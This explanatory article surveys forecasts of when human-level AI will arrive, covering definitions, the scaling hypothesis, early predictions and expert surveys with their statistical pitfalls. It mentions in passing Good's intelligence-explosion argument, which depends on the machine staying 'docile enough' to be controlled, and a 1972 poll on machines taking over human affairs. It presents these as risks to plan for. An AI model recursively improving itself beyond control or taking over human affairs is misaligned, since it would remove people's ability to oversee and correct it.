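# When human-level AI will arrive: the forecasts, the claim that scale is enough, and the missing plans for an early arrival

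## What is being forecast, and what the scaling claim says

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all cognitive work, such as writing, programming, diagnosing and planning. An older name for it is "strong AI", though philosophers also use that term for a different idea, machines with conscious minds. Computer scientists have been forecasting the arrival of human-level AI since about 1950, and for many years AI researchers in surveys gave it an even chance of arriving by around 2050.

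From about 2020 some researchers argued that known methods would reach human-level AI sooner if developers simply gave them far more computing power and data. Others worried less about the most likely date than about an early one, because governments and companies had no way to recognise an early arrival and no settled response to it. People on all sides often use the same words for different things, including the name of what they are forecasting.

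### Human-level AI, HLMI, FAOL and AGI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 using two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines working without human help can do every task better than people can, and at lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury. Both also came with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so they are met once the machines could be built, even if no employer uses them.

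The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had earlier used "HLMI" for a weaker standard, a machine that matches or beats a typical person in most professions.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions. One, from the charter of the company OpenAI, refers to "most economically valuable work" without specifying which work counts or how much "most" is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) requires human performance or better on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and tests for it in ten areas, including memory, reasoning and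 perception. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The forecasting website Metaculus needs a question it can settle, so it uses a list of feats (summarised in *How Far Are We From AGI*, 2024): passing a two-hour conversation test against suspicious judges, scoring highly on hard cognitive tests, and assembling a model car by robot.

| Term | What the machines must be able to do | Does physical work count? |
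|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | Match people across most or all cognitive work | No |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Most professions, as well as a typical person | In part |
| FAOL, Grace and colleagues | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
| AGI, OpenAI charter | Most economically valuable work, at human level or above | Unclear |
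| AGI, Bengio and colleagues | All or almost all cognitive tasks, at human level or above | No |
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult in ten cognitive areas | No |
| AGI, Metaculus | Pass a fixed list of tests, one of them robotic | Yes |

The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. Suppose that in 2032 a company builds Deskhand, a system that does legal work, accounting, programming and scientific analysis better and more cheaply than any professional, but cannot control a robot well enough to wire a house or remove an appendix. Deskhand is human-level AI, and it is AGI by the two cognitive definitions. It is not HLMI in the survey's sense, because wiring a house is a task, and it does not bring FAOL, because surgeon and electrician are occupations. If good enough robots take until 2060, a forecaster who said 2032 for AGI and one who said 2060 for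 HLMI would both be right. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a purely cognitive standard leaves out skills such as locomotion and so is not really general.

A question's wording can change the forecast date even when the definitions barely differ. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Yet the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116. The survey team does not know why. People asked about FAOL had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made automation seem harder. They may also have pictured more physical work, or ignored the instruction to disregard adoption. That last mistake is easy to make, and Sarma and colleagues make it when they describe FAOL as requiring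 economic deployment. The gap of about seventy years between two nearly identical milestones is a reason to treat any single survey date as uncertain.

Forecasting deployment is separate from forecasting when AGI will first exist. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be correct, because the economist is predicting when AGI will change the economy.

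### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast that gives, for each year, the probability that human-level AI will have arrived by then. Within a forecast, this probability never falls from one year to the next. The median year is when it reaches 50%, so the forecaster thinks arrival by that year is as likely as arrival later or never. Similarly, the forecaster sees a 10% chance of arrival by the 10% year and a 90% chance by the 90% year.

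Grace and colleagues asked each person for three points on such a curve. Half the respondents gave the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance of arrival within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The team fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. For HLMI, the averaged curve passed 10% in 2027, about four years after the survey, and 50% in 2047.

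An averaged curve doesn't show how individual researchers' views differ. It would reach 10% in 2027 if every researcher gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by that year, or if one in ten were certain of it and the rest thought it impossible.

The same arithmetic applies to a median of 2050. Three forecasters in 2026 could all give that median and use gamma curves, but differ in how sure they are.

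| Forecaster's curve | 10% year | Median year | 90% year | Chance of arrival by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 2030 | 2050 | 2106 | 25% |
| Middling | 2034 | 2050 | 2082 | 16% |
| Narrow | 2037 | 2050 | 2070 | 7% |

The wide curve is the easiest to check by hand because it assumes that human-level AI, if it has not yet arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year. The probability that it is still absent then halves every 24 years, and the chance of arrival within ten years is 1 − (1/2)^(10/24), or about 25%. The three rows use gamma curves with shape values of 1, 2 and 4. To keep the 2050 median and get the ten-year chance below 1% with a gamma curve, a forecaster has to be 80% sure that the date falls within a span of about twenty years. That would be a bold claim, given how far a change of wording moved the survey's answers.

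Forecasts come from three main sources. Surveys collect the estimates of AI researchers, who know the technology but have no particular skill at forecasting. Models extend a measurable trend, such as growth in the computing power used in training or in the length of task that AI systems can finish, to a level that the modeller equates with human ability. Panels of trained forecasters and open platforms such as Metaculus pool the estimates of people who practise on questions with checkable answers.

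Forecasts from different sources can differ by decades. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that keeps a running overview of such forecasts, reported in its May 2023 update that medians were in the 2050s for recent surveys and in the 2030s for prediction markets and platforms. Differing definitions may again explain part of the gap. Sarma and colleagues note that a platform has to pick criteria it can verify, which makes the target narrower and probably easier to meet.

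### Neural networks, training and compute

The scaling claim is about neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all of today's general-purpose AI. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a "weight", combines the results and passes a number on. A weight sets how strongly two units are connected. The weights and some other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and programmers don't choose their values.

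Training sets the network's parameters. The network receives an example and produces an output. An algorithm then measures how wrong the output is and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats an enormous number of times. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an image network, where early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

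A large language model is a neural network that learns from a vast amount of text, usually by predicting what comes next. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) illustrates this process with the phrase "Jefferson was President after". At first the network learns only that some letters are more common than others. Later it learns words, then which words tend to appear together, and eventually it predicts "Washington" because Washington held office before Jefferson. Developers usually then train the network further by rewarding useful or correct answers.

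Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model. OpenAI's GPT-3, the 2020 model that prompted Branwen's essay, had 175 billion parameters, and its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. According to Sarma and colleagues, the training compute of leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Even at the lower rate, it grows a thousandfold in five years. Scaling a model means increasing its parameters, training data and compute together. More recently, developers have also scaled the compute a model uses to answer, by letting it work through intermediate steps first.

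### Three strengths of the scaling claim

People who say that "scaling works" may mean any of three things, and evidence for the mildest does not establish the boldest.

**Scale helps reliably.** A larger network with more data and compute makes fewer errors, and researchers can predict how many fewer from a fitted formula called a scaling law. The formula predicts measured error, for instance in guessing the next word, but not which abilities a given drop in error will bring. Few people in the debate dispute this, and Sarma and colleagues observe that both sides expect scores on standard tests to keep rising.

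**Scale is the main driver.** On this view, growth in compute and data explains most of the progress so far, and new ideas explain less. Grace and colleagues asked their respondents about a version of this claim: how much progress would the field have lost over the previous decade with only half as much of each input? The researchers thought that a smaller fall in the price of computing would have hurt progress most, and that less researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have hurt it least. But they judged every input substantial, and the differences were modest, so the survey team took the result as evidence against the idea that cheap computing dominates. The evidence is weak either way, because suspiciously many people answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misread the question.

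**Scale alone is enough.** This is the scaling hypothesis. In Branwen's strong form, once researchers have a design that can grow, they need only train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. In the weak form, which he attributes to the AI laboratory DeepMind as of 2020, each component scales, but researchers must still discover the right components one by one, perhaps over another decade or two. He writes that the strong form could have failed if, for example, the necessary text exceeded all the text in existence, or the network went on absorbing surface facts without ever learning to reason. He concluded from GPT-3 that neither had happened yet.

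The claim that scale is enough is imprecise, because most of its defenders also allow for incremental improvements, such as better training techniques and access to outside tools. If every improvement counts as incremental after the fact, no result could refute the claim. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether much larger models succeed at kinds of problem unlike any in their training. Either success or failure on such problems would be harder to explain away.

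The three claims have different implications for when human-level AI will arrive. If scale is enough, the date depends mainly on money, chips, electricity and data, and a forecaster can try to calculate it. The date could still be late, because the necessary scale might cost more than anyone will pay. If a discovery is missing, nobody can calculate when it will come, though someone could make it next year.

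### What would count as a plan

A contingency plan sets out in advance a trigger, a decision-maker and an action. The trigger is an observable sign. Sarma and colleagues give two examples: AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. They propose these as signals to revise assumptions and do not attach a response to them. A complete plan might say that if a government testing body confirms the first sign, a named minister must decide within ten days whether to require outside inspection of the laboratory's strongest models before further use. A promise to "monitor developments closely" is incomplete because it has no trigger or action, and so is a list of emergency powers with no one assigned to use them.

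Choosing the trigger is hard for the same reason that defining AGI is hard. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, concludes that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Officials could therefore disagree about whether a trigger tied to "the arrival of AGI" had been met. Tying the trigger to a particular task avoids much of this disagreement.

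Preparing for an early date has drawbacks too. Sarma and colleagues mention compliance costs that favour large firms over start-ups, restrictions that hamper defensive uses of AI, and research that never takes place. These are much stronger objections to acting now on the assumption that arrival is near than to deciding now what to do if a sign of it appears, since such a plan commits nobody until then. Military planners already prepare this way for attacks they consider unlikely.

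In early 2026, some leaders of the main AI laboratories said AGI was one to four years away, much sooner than the survey medians. They may be mistaken, and they have commercial reasons to sound confident. But such dates are compatible with the survey results, and the scaling hypothesis, if true, describes how AGI could arrive that soon. This raises the question of what follows if AGI arrives earlier than the median forecast.

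## 1950 to 2011: early predictions and the first surveys

Several founders of the field expected machines to match people before 2000. Sceptics often cite their predictions as a reason to distrust anyone who names a near date, including the laboratory leaders who now expect AGI within a few years. But only a handful of people made those predictions, and some of them meant less than later quotations suggest. Respondents to the one survey from the period gave much later dates.

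### Turing, Simon and Minsky

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game, later known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits could play well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. The Manchester computer of his day stored about 165,000 digits, so his prediction assumed a 6,000-fold increase. Ordinary personal computers had roughly 10⁹ digits of memory by 2000, but no program had met his standard by then. Large language models met it in the 2020s. The standard was well short of human-level AI, since a machine that meets it may still be unable to do a person's job.

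Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original texts of many early predictions in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The most quoted is by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted that in twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, when a book reprinted it, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which makes it due in 1980. Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

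Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But comparative advantage concerns who does which job most economically. Even if machines could do every job, people would still do those in which the machines' lead was smallest. Simon's claim was therefore weaker than HLMI, which also requires machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. It still covered all work, though, and by 1980 it had plainly failed.

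Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 then, and he died in 2016. In 1967 he said that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell in the 1990s, when AI programs could still do only narrow tasks.

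In 1970 the magazine *Life* quoted Minsky making an even bolder prediction, that a machine with average human intelligence would arrive in three to eight years. He probably didn't say it. He denied the quote, and the reporter, Brad Darrach, made other mistakes in the article, misspelling the name of the robot he was writing about and calling Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser adds that most early AI publications don't include predicted dates. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

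### Good's argument that machines would design better machines

The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good gave a reason why the date would matter when he predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines such a machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

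Good's argument begins with a machine well above human level. He guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He also assumed, without offering evidence, that each round of improvement would make the next at least as easy. The process could slow down if good ideas instead become harder to find.

Good was right about much of the method. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn by positive and negative reinforcement and handle ordinary language well. He had also made an early version of the scaling claim (Good, 1962). He suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that a great deal more money would then probably produce the equivalent of a human baby, and a little more would produce a baby Newton.

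His predicted dates were wrong, and he revised them several times. In 1959 he guessed about 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, and by 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years.

### Michie's poll of 1972

In a poll reported by Michie (1973) in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field of AI estimated how many years would pass before there was a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". According to Muehlhauser, 27% answered 20 years or less, 32% between 20 and 50 years, and 42% more than 50. They were not asked how confident they were.

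The median depends on how one interprets the middle group's answers. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) treats everyone in that group as having answered "50 years", which puts the median at 2022. If they meant any time from 20 to 50 years ahead, and their answers were spread evenly over that range, the median is about 2014.

On either reading, these scientists were much more cautious than Simon or Minsky. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three quarters of them had not yet been proved wrong. By the end of 2022, nearly three in five had been, and the rest may still be right. They had the advantage of answering sixteen years after the field's founding conference at Dartmouth College, when many early hopes had already failed. Even so, the poll covers about ten times as many people as the well-known predictions and is better evidence of what the profession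 believed.

The poll also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who replied called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. In June 1972 Michie and nine other men met at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, to discuss such threats. Michie's article lists possible countermeasures, including audits of computer programs. But according to *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the meeting, the participants called it "too early" to speculate about the effects on society and put off action until the technology was more capable. The history attributes this partly to fears for their funding. The postponement had no specific trigger for action, so nobody could have said when it ended.

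### Reading a date off the price of computing

After about 1973, Muehlhauser found, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might come in the next few decades. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three by individuals from 1971 to 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. All three extrapolated computing power, a method that the inventor Ray Kurzweil later made famous. It has three steps:

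1. **Estimate the brain's operations per second.** In 1997 Moravec put the work of the retina at about 10⁹ computer instructions a second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times larger, which gives 10¹⁴ for the whole. Kurzweil in 1999 multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶.
2. **Extrapolate the price of computing.** The amount that a fixed sum buys had been doubling every year or two for decades, and both men assumed that this would continue.
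3. **Read off the year in which an affordable machine matches the brain.** Moravec's answer was the 2020s. Kurzweil's was about 2020 for a computer costing $1,000. He allowed more time for the software and expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued that superhuman AI would arrive by about 2033, based on similar estimates and an account of how the software might be developed.

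The predicted date depends surprisingly little on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Kurzweil's estimate is 200 times Moravec's, but a factor of 200 is fewer than eight doublings. If computing per dollar doubles every eighteen months, that difference changes the predicted date by about eleven years.

Critics rejected a different premise, that sufficient hardware would lead to human-level AI without major new ideas. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that even with ten billion circuit elements, engineers would not know how to connect them to simulate a brain. In 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, replied to Kurzweil that the software would require a scientific understanding of the mind, which becomes harder to gain as scientists uncover more of the brain's complexity.

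Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from insight. People forecast grind fairly well, but nobody can say when an insight will come. An extrapolation of computing power treats AI as pure grind, so it is valid only if the forecaster has shown that no insight is missing. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step. Their example of a problem needing insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will settle such a conjecture, even though they know what they are trying to prove, whereas AI forecasters do not know which insights, if any, are missing.

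Neural networks that learn their own connections offer a partial answer to Shannon, and later compute-based forecasts rely on it.

### The small surveys of 2005 to 2011

AI Impacts knows of no survey between Michie's and 2005. Most of the surveys from then to 2011 were small, and several polled attendees of a particular conference. The one large survey, by Klein in 2007, was an informal online poll.

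| Year | Survey | People | Who they were | Milestone | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Bainbridge | 26 | Contributors to reports on converging technologies | Machines functionally equivalent to the brain | 2085 |
| 2006 | AI@50 | Not listed | Academics and students at an AI conference | Computers simulate every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 |
| 2007 | Klein | 888 | Respondents to an informal online poll | AI surpasses human-level intelligence | Between 2030 and 2050 |
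| 2009 | AGI-09 | 21 | Attendees of a conference on AGI | Passing the Turing test | 2040 |
| 2011 | AGI-11 | 60 | Attendees of a conference on AGI | Not listed | Not listed |
| 2011 | Winter Intelligence | 35 | Attendees of a conference on AGI's impacts | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |

The AGI-09 group also gave 2020 as its 10% year and 2075 as its 90% year.

Of the conference surveys, those at AGI meetings gave the earliest median dates. People who think AGI is achievable soon are more likely to work on it, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But AI Impacts notes that these researchers probably have the most relevant knowledge. A separate AI Impacts page, *AI Timelines*, estimates the bias from optimistic experts at decades.

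These surveys cannot show how large it is, because the two groups answered different questions. The AGI-09 group predicted when AI would pass a conversation test, and the AI@50 group predicted when AI would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Some of the gap between 2040 and "after 2056" must come from the second question being harder.

### Armstrong and Sotala's study, and the error in it

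Armstrong and Sotala tried to assess the whole record at once, using a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He took the midpoint if the prediction gave a range, and the year with a 50% chance if it gave one. When a prediction was about somewhat weaker or stronger AI, he used its date unchanged.

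The dates disagreed widely, often by fifty years, but many clustered 16 to 25 years ahead. That range included 21 of the 62 predictions (34%) that the study attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 (39%) that it attributed to non-experts. One explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the work seem important but far enough away that nobody will check it during the predictor's career. Armstrong and Sotala called the clustering weak evidence for this. They found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

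Their most quoted conclusion was that expert and non-expert predictions were indistinguishable, and that both resembled 15 predictions that had already failed. This resemblance is less damning than it sounds, because only predictions of fairly early dates could have failed by 2012.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date. One label in that column, "expert authority", covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. That label applied to 62 predictions. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding rested on an error.

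Armstrong then sorted the predictors by field, and AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives his results. Dates 10 to 25 years ahead made up 54% of the predictions by AGI researchers and 47% of those by futurists, but only 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of those by everyone else. So people did tend to predict AI in about twenty years, especially those most committed to the idea.

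AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data, with 65 predictions. AI Impacts removed duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and surveys that the original had counted as one prediction each, and it added some missing predictions. It also interpreted some statements differently. For example, Armstrong's midpoint rule could turn "within about 100 years" into 50 years, whereas AI Impacts recorded 100.

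The cleaned data confirm that predictors' ages had almost no relation to the dates they predicted (a correlation of −0.017), but groups of predictors differed clearly. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. All six predictions made before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away, and 30 years was the median for the whole set. If each had an even chance of falling below that median, the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64, so the early optimism was probably real.

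### How far to discount later forecasts

Most of the people in this record volunteered their predictions, which is a reason to adjust for who is speaking. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which commissioned the database, warned that people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to predict it in public. A reader in 2026 might reasonably add some years to a date announced by the head of an AI company. The same correction does not apply to a survey that invites everyone who published at a large conference, though such surveys have other problems.

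The early failures are much weaker evidence that a particular later forecast is wrong. The failed forecasts came from a few people who mostly gave their impressions and had little measured progress to extrapolate. Moravec and Kurzweil did extrapolate a measured trend, and their dates fall in the 2020s or later, so the failures before 2000 are not evidence against their forecasts.

Armstrong and Sotala advised dramatically increasing the uncertainty in any forecast. Widening a forecast centred on 2050 without moving its median puts more probability on the next ten years. Their advice therefore makes an early arrival harder to rule out, although sceptics may take it as a reason to dismiss early dates.

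## 2012 to 2019: how expert surveys arrived at a date near 2050

Between 2012 and 2019, three surveys, larger than most earlier ones, asked researchers how likely human-level AI was by various dates. Their headline median years ranged from 2040 to 2061. The common claim that experts expect human-level AI around 2050 is based largely on these surveys. The median year depends on whom the survey teams asked, how they combined the answers and, above all, how they worded the question.

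### Three surveys

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom polled four groups for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016): people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two conferences on AGI and its impacts, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field (the "Top 100"). Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 (31%) replied. The poll used the weaker meaning of HLMI, which covers only most human professions. It asked respondents by what year they would see a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that such HLMI exists. For each probability, they could choose a year up to 5000 or tick "never".

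Across all 170 replies, the median years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The Top 100, of whom 29 replied, gave 2024, 2050 and 2070. The overall 50% year is earlier mainly because 72 of the replies came from the AGI conference attendees, whose median was 2040. The other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050.

In 2016 a second team surveyed researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 people and received 352 replies, or 21%. They used the stricter definition of HLMI, which covers every task. According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, they asked some respondents "How many years until you expect" a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI existing, and others "How likely is it that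 HLMI exists" in 10, 20 and 40 years. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061).

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a third survey, from 2019. The team contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences, and 524 (20%) replied. Only 289 of these gave a usable forecast for human-level machine intelligence, also shortened to HLMI. The team defined it as the point when machines could collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the "median human paid to do that task". The three years were 2034, 2060 and 2107.

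Zhang and colleagues also asked the 352 people from 2016 the original, stricter question again. They received 84 replies and could match 49 people to their earlier answers. Over the three years, this group's median year for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076.

With so few people, the change could easily be due to chance, and the forecasts of the two halves of the group shifted in opposite directions. Among the 22 who estimated probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Among the 27 who estimated years, the median wait for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, which moves the date from about 2063 to about 2059.

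| Survey and group | Replies | Forecasts used | 10% year | Median year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, all four groups | 170 of 549 | Up to 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| 2012–13, Top 100 | 29 of 100 | Up to 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| 2016, as first published | 352 of 1,634 | Not listed | 2025 | 2061 | Not listed |
| 2016, reanalysed in 2022 | Same data | Not listed | 2032 | 2058 | 2106 |
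| 2019, new respondents | 524 of 2,652 | 289 | 2034 | 2060 | 2107 |
| Recontacted group, answers from 2016 | 84 of 352 | 49 | 2037 | 2062 | 2105 |
| Recontacted group, answers from 2019 | Same people | 49 | 2042 | 2076 | 2134 |

### From three answers to one date

Because everyone had answered in years, Müller and Bostrom could simply take the median answer at each probability. The mean answer for a 50% chance was 2081, four decades later than the median, because a few people named very distant dates. Müller and Bostrom also left out anyone who ticked "never", which was 7 people for a 50% chance and 28 for a 90% chance.

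In the 2016 and 2019 surveys, half of the respondents gave years and half gave probabilities, so the teams could not combine the answers into one median. Instead, both teams fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers, as the 2023 survey's team did later. A computer chose each curve's two adjustable numbers, its shape and scale, to minimise the squared vertical gaps between the curve and the three points. The 2016 team then averaged the curves.

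Suppose three researchers answer in 2016. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each thinks HLMI has the same chance of arriving every year until it arrives. Each researcher's three answers then lie exactly on a gamma curve.

| Respondent | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 37 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 | 10 | 33 | 92% |
| Ben | 9 | 60 | 199 | 35% |
| Carla | 15 | 100 | 332 | 23% |

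The median of their medians is Ben's 60 years, or 2076. But the average of the three chances in the last column is 50%, so the averaged curve reaches its median after 37 years, in 2053. The difference comes from Ada, who gives HLMI a 92% chance of arriving by 2053, which raises the average more than Carla's doubts lower it.

Averaging is also sensitive to extremely late forecasts. If Carla's median were 1,000 years instead of 100, the averaged curve's median would move from 2053 to 2073, while the median of the medians would stay at 2076.

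Zhang and colleagues preferred a method that resists outliers. They took the median of everyone's shape values and the median of everyone's scale values, and drew the group's curve from those two numbers. For Ada, Ben and Carla, this reproduces Ben's curve. They cite evidence that the method gives more accurate forecasts.

This explains why people quote different dates from the 2016 survey. The original team averaged the curves and got 2061. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the same data with their own method, to compare it with the 2019 results, and got 2058. People also quote 2057. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), that is the median reply of the people who answered in years, with no curves involved.

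The four-year gap between 2057 and 2061 hardly matters, but the early end of the curve moved more. Averaging put the 10% year at 2025, while the median method put it at 2032. In the invented example, the averaged curve passes 10% after about four years because Ada contributes most of the early probability, whereas Ben's curve takes nine years to get there. Anyone interested in an early arrival therefore needs to know which method produced the number.

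Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tested these choices on a 2023 survey that repeated the 2016 questions. He found that the type of curve has little effect, because the group's result barely changed when he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match every answer exactly. Some of the gamma curves did fit badly, though, since a gamma curve usually cannot pass through all three of a person's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

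Taking the median of the curves instead of their average moved the early dates later and the late dates earlier, which made the group look more confident. Adamczewski says he has very little confidence that this is an improvement. The largest change came from his decision to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and give them equal weight.

| Question and method, 2023 data | 20% year | Median year | 80% year |
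|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, averaged curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, averaged curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 results from averaging. If enough respondents put the chance near zero, the average cannot reach 80%, however sure the others are. The combined median of 2073 is 26 years later than the HLMI date, almost entirely because it includes FAOL. No choice of curve changed the date by that much.

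### How the wording moves the date

The 2016 respondents' answers implied a later arrival of HLMI when they were asked for a probability than when they were asked for a year. Respondents asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of only 30%. The team had assigned the two versions at random, so the two groups were presumably much alike, and researchers with settled opinions should have given matching answers. AI Impacts reports the same pattern for most of the other questions.

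Ross Gruetzemacher and two colleagues, in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), objected that no statistical analysis supported this finding. The 2016 paper does contain one, though the evidence is not strong: respondents who gave years expected HLMI about 29% sooner, with a p-value of 0.04. The 2019 survey found a larger effect, of about 43%. Zhang and colleagues report it as 57%, but that figure is the coefficient on a logarithmic scale. They add that the effect would not be statistically significant after a correction for the number of variables they tested. Nobody has established why the effect occurs or which version of the question gives better forecasts, so the survey teams count both equally.

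The difference between HLMI and FAOL is far larger. In the 2016 survey, the averaged curve for HLMI reached 50% in 2061, while the one for FAOL reached it in 2138, 122 years after the survey. This 77-year gap is similar to the one in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts points out that the order is also backwards, since FAOL should come first or at the same time.

The conflict is larger in the raw answers. Among people who estimated probabilities, the median chance of arrival within 20 years was 10% for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 0.01% for full automation of labor (FAOL).

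The two questions did differ in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question came at the end of a sequence in which people first dated four jobs and then named a job that they expected to be among the last to go. Those who answered in years gave these medians for a 50% chance:

| Milestone | Median wait in years |
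|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 |
| Surgeon | 30 |
| AI researcher | 50 |
| A job among the last to go | 100 |
| FAOL | 90 |
| HLMI (different respondents) | 40 |

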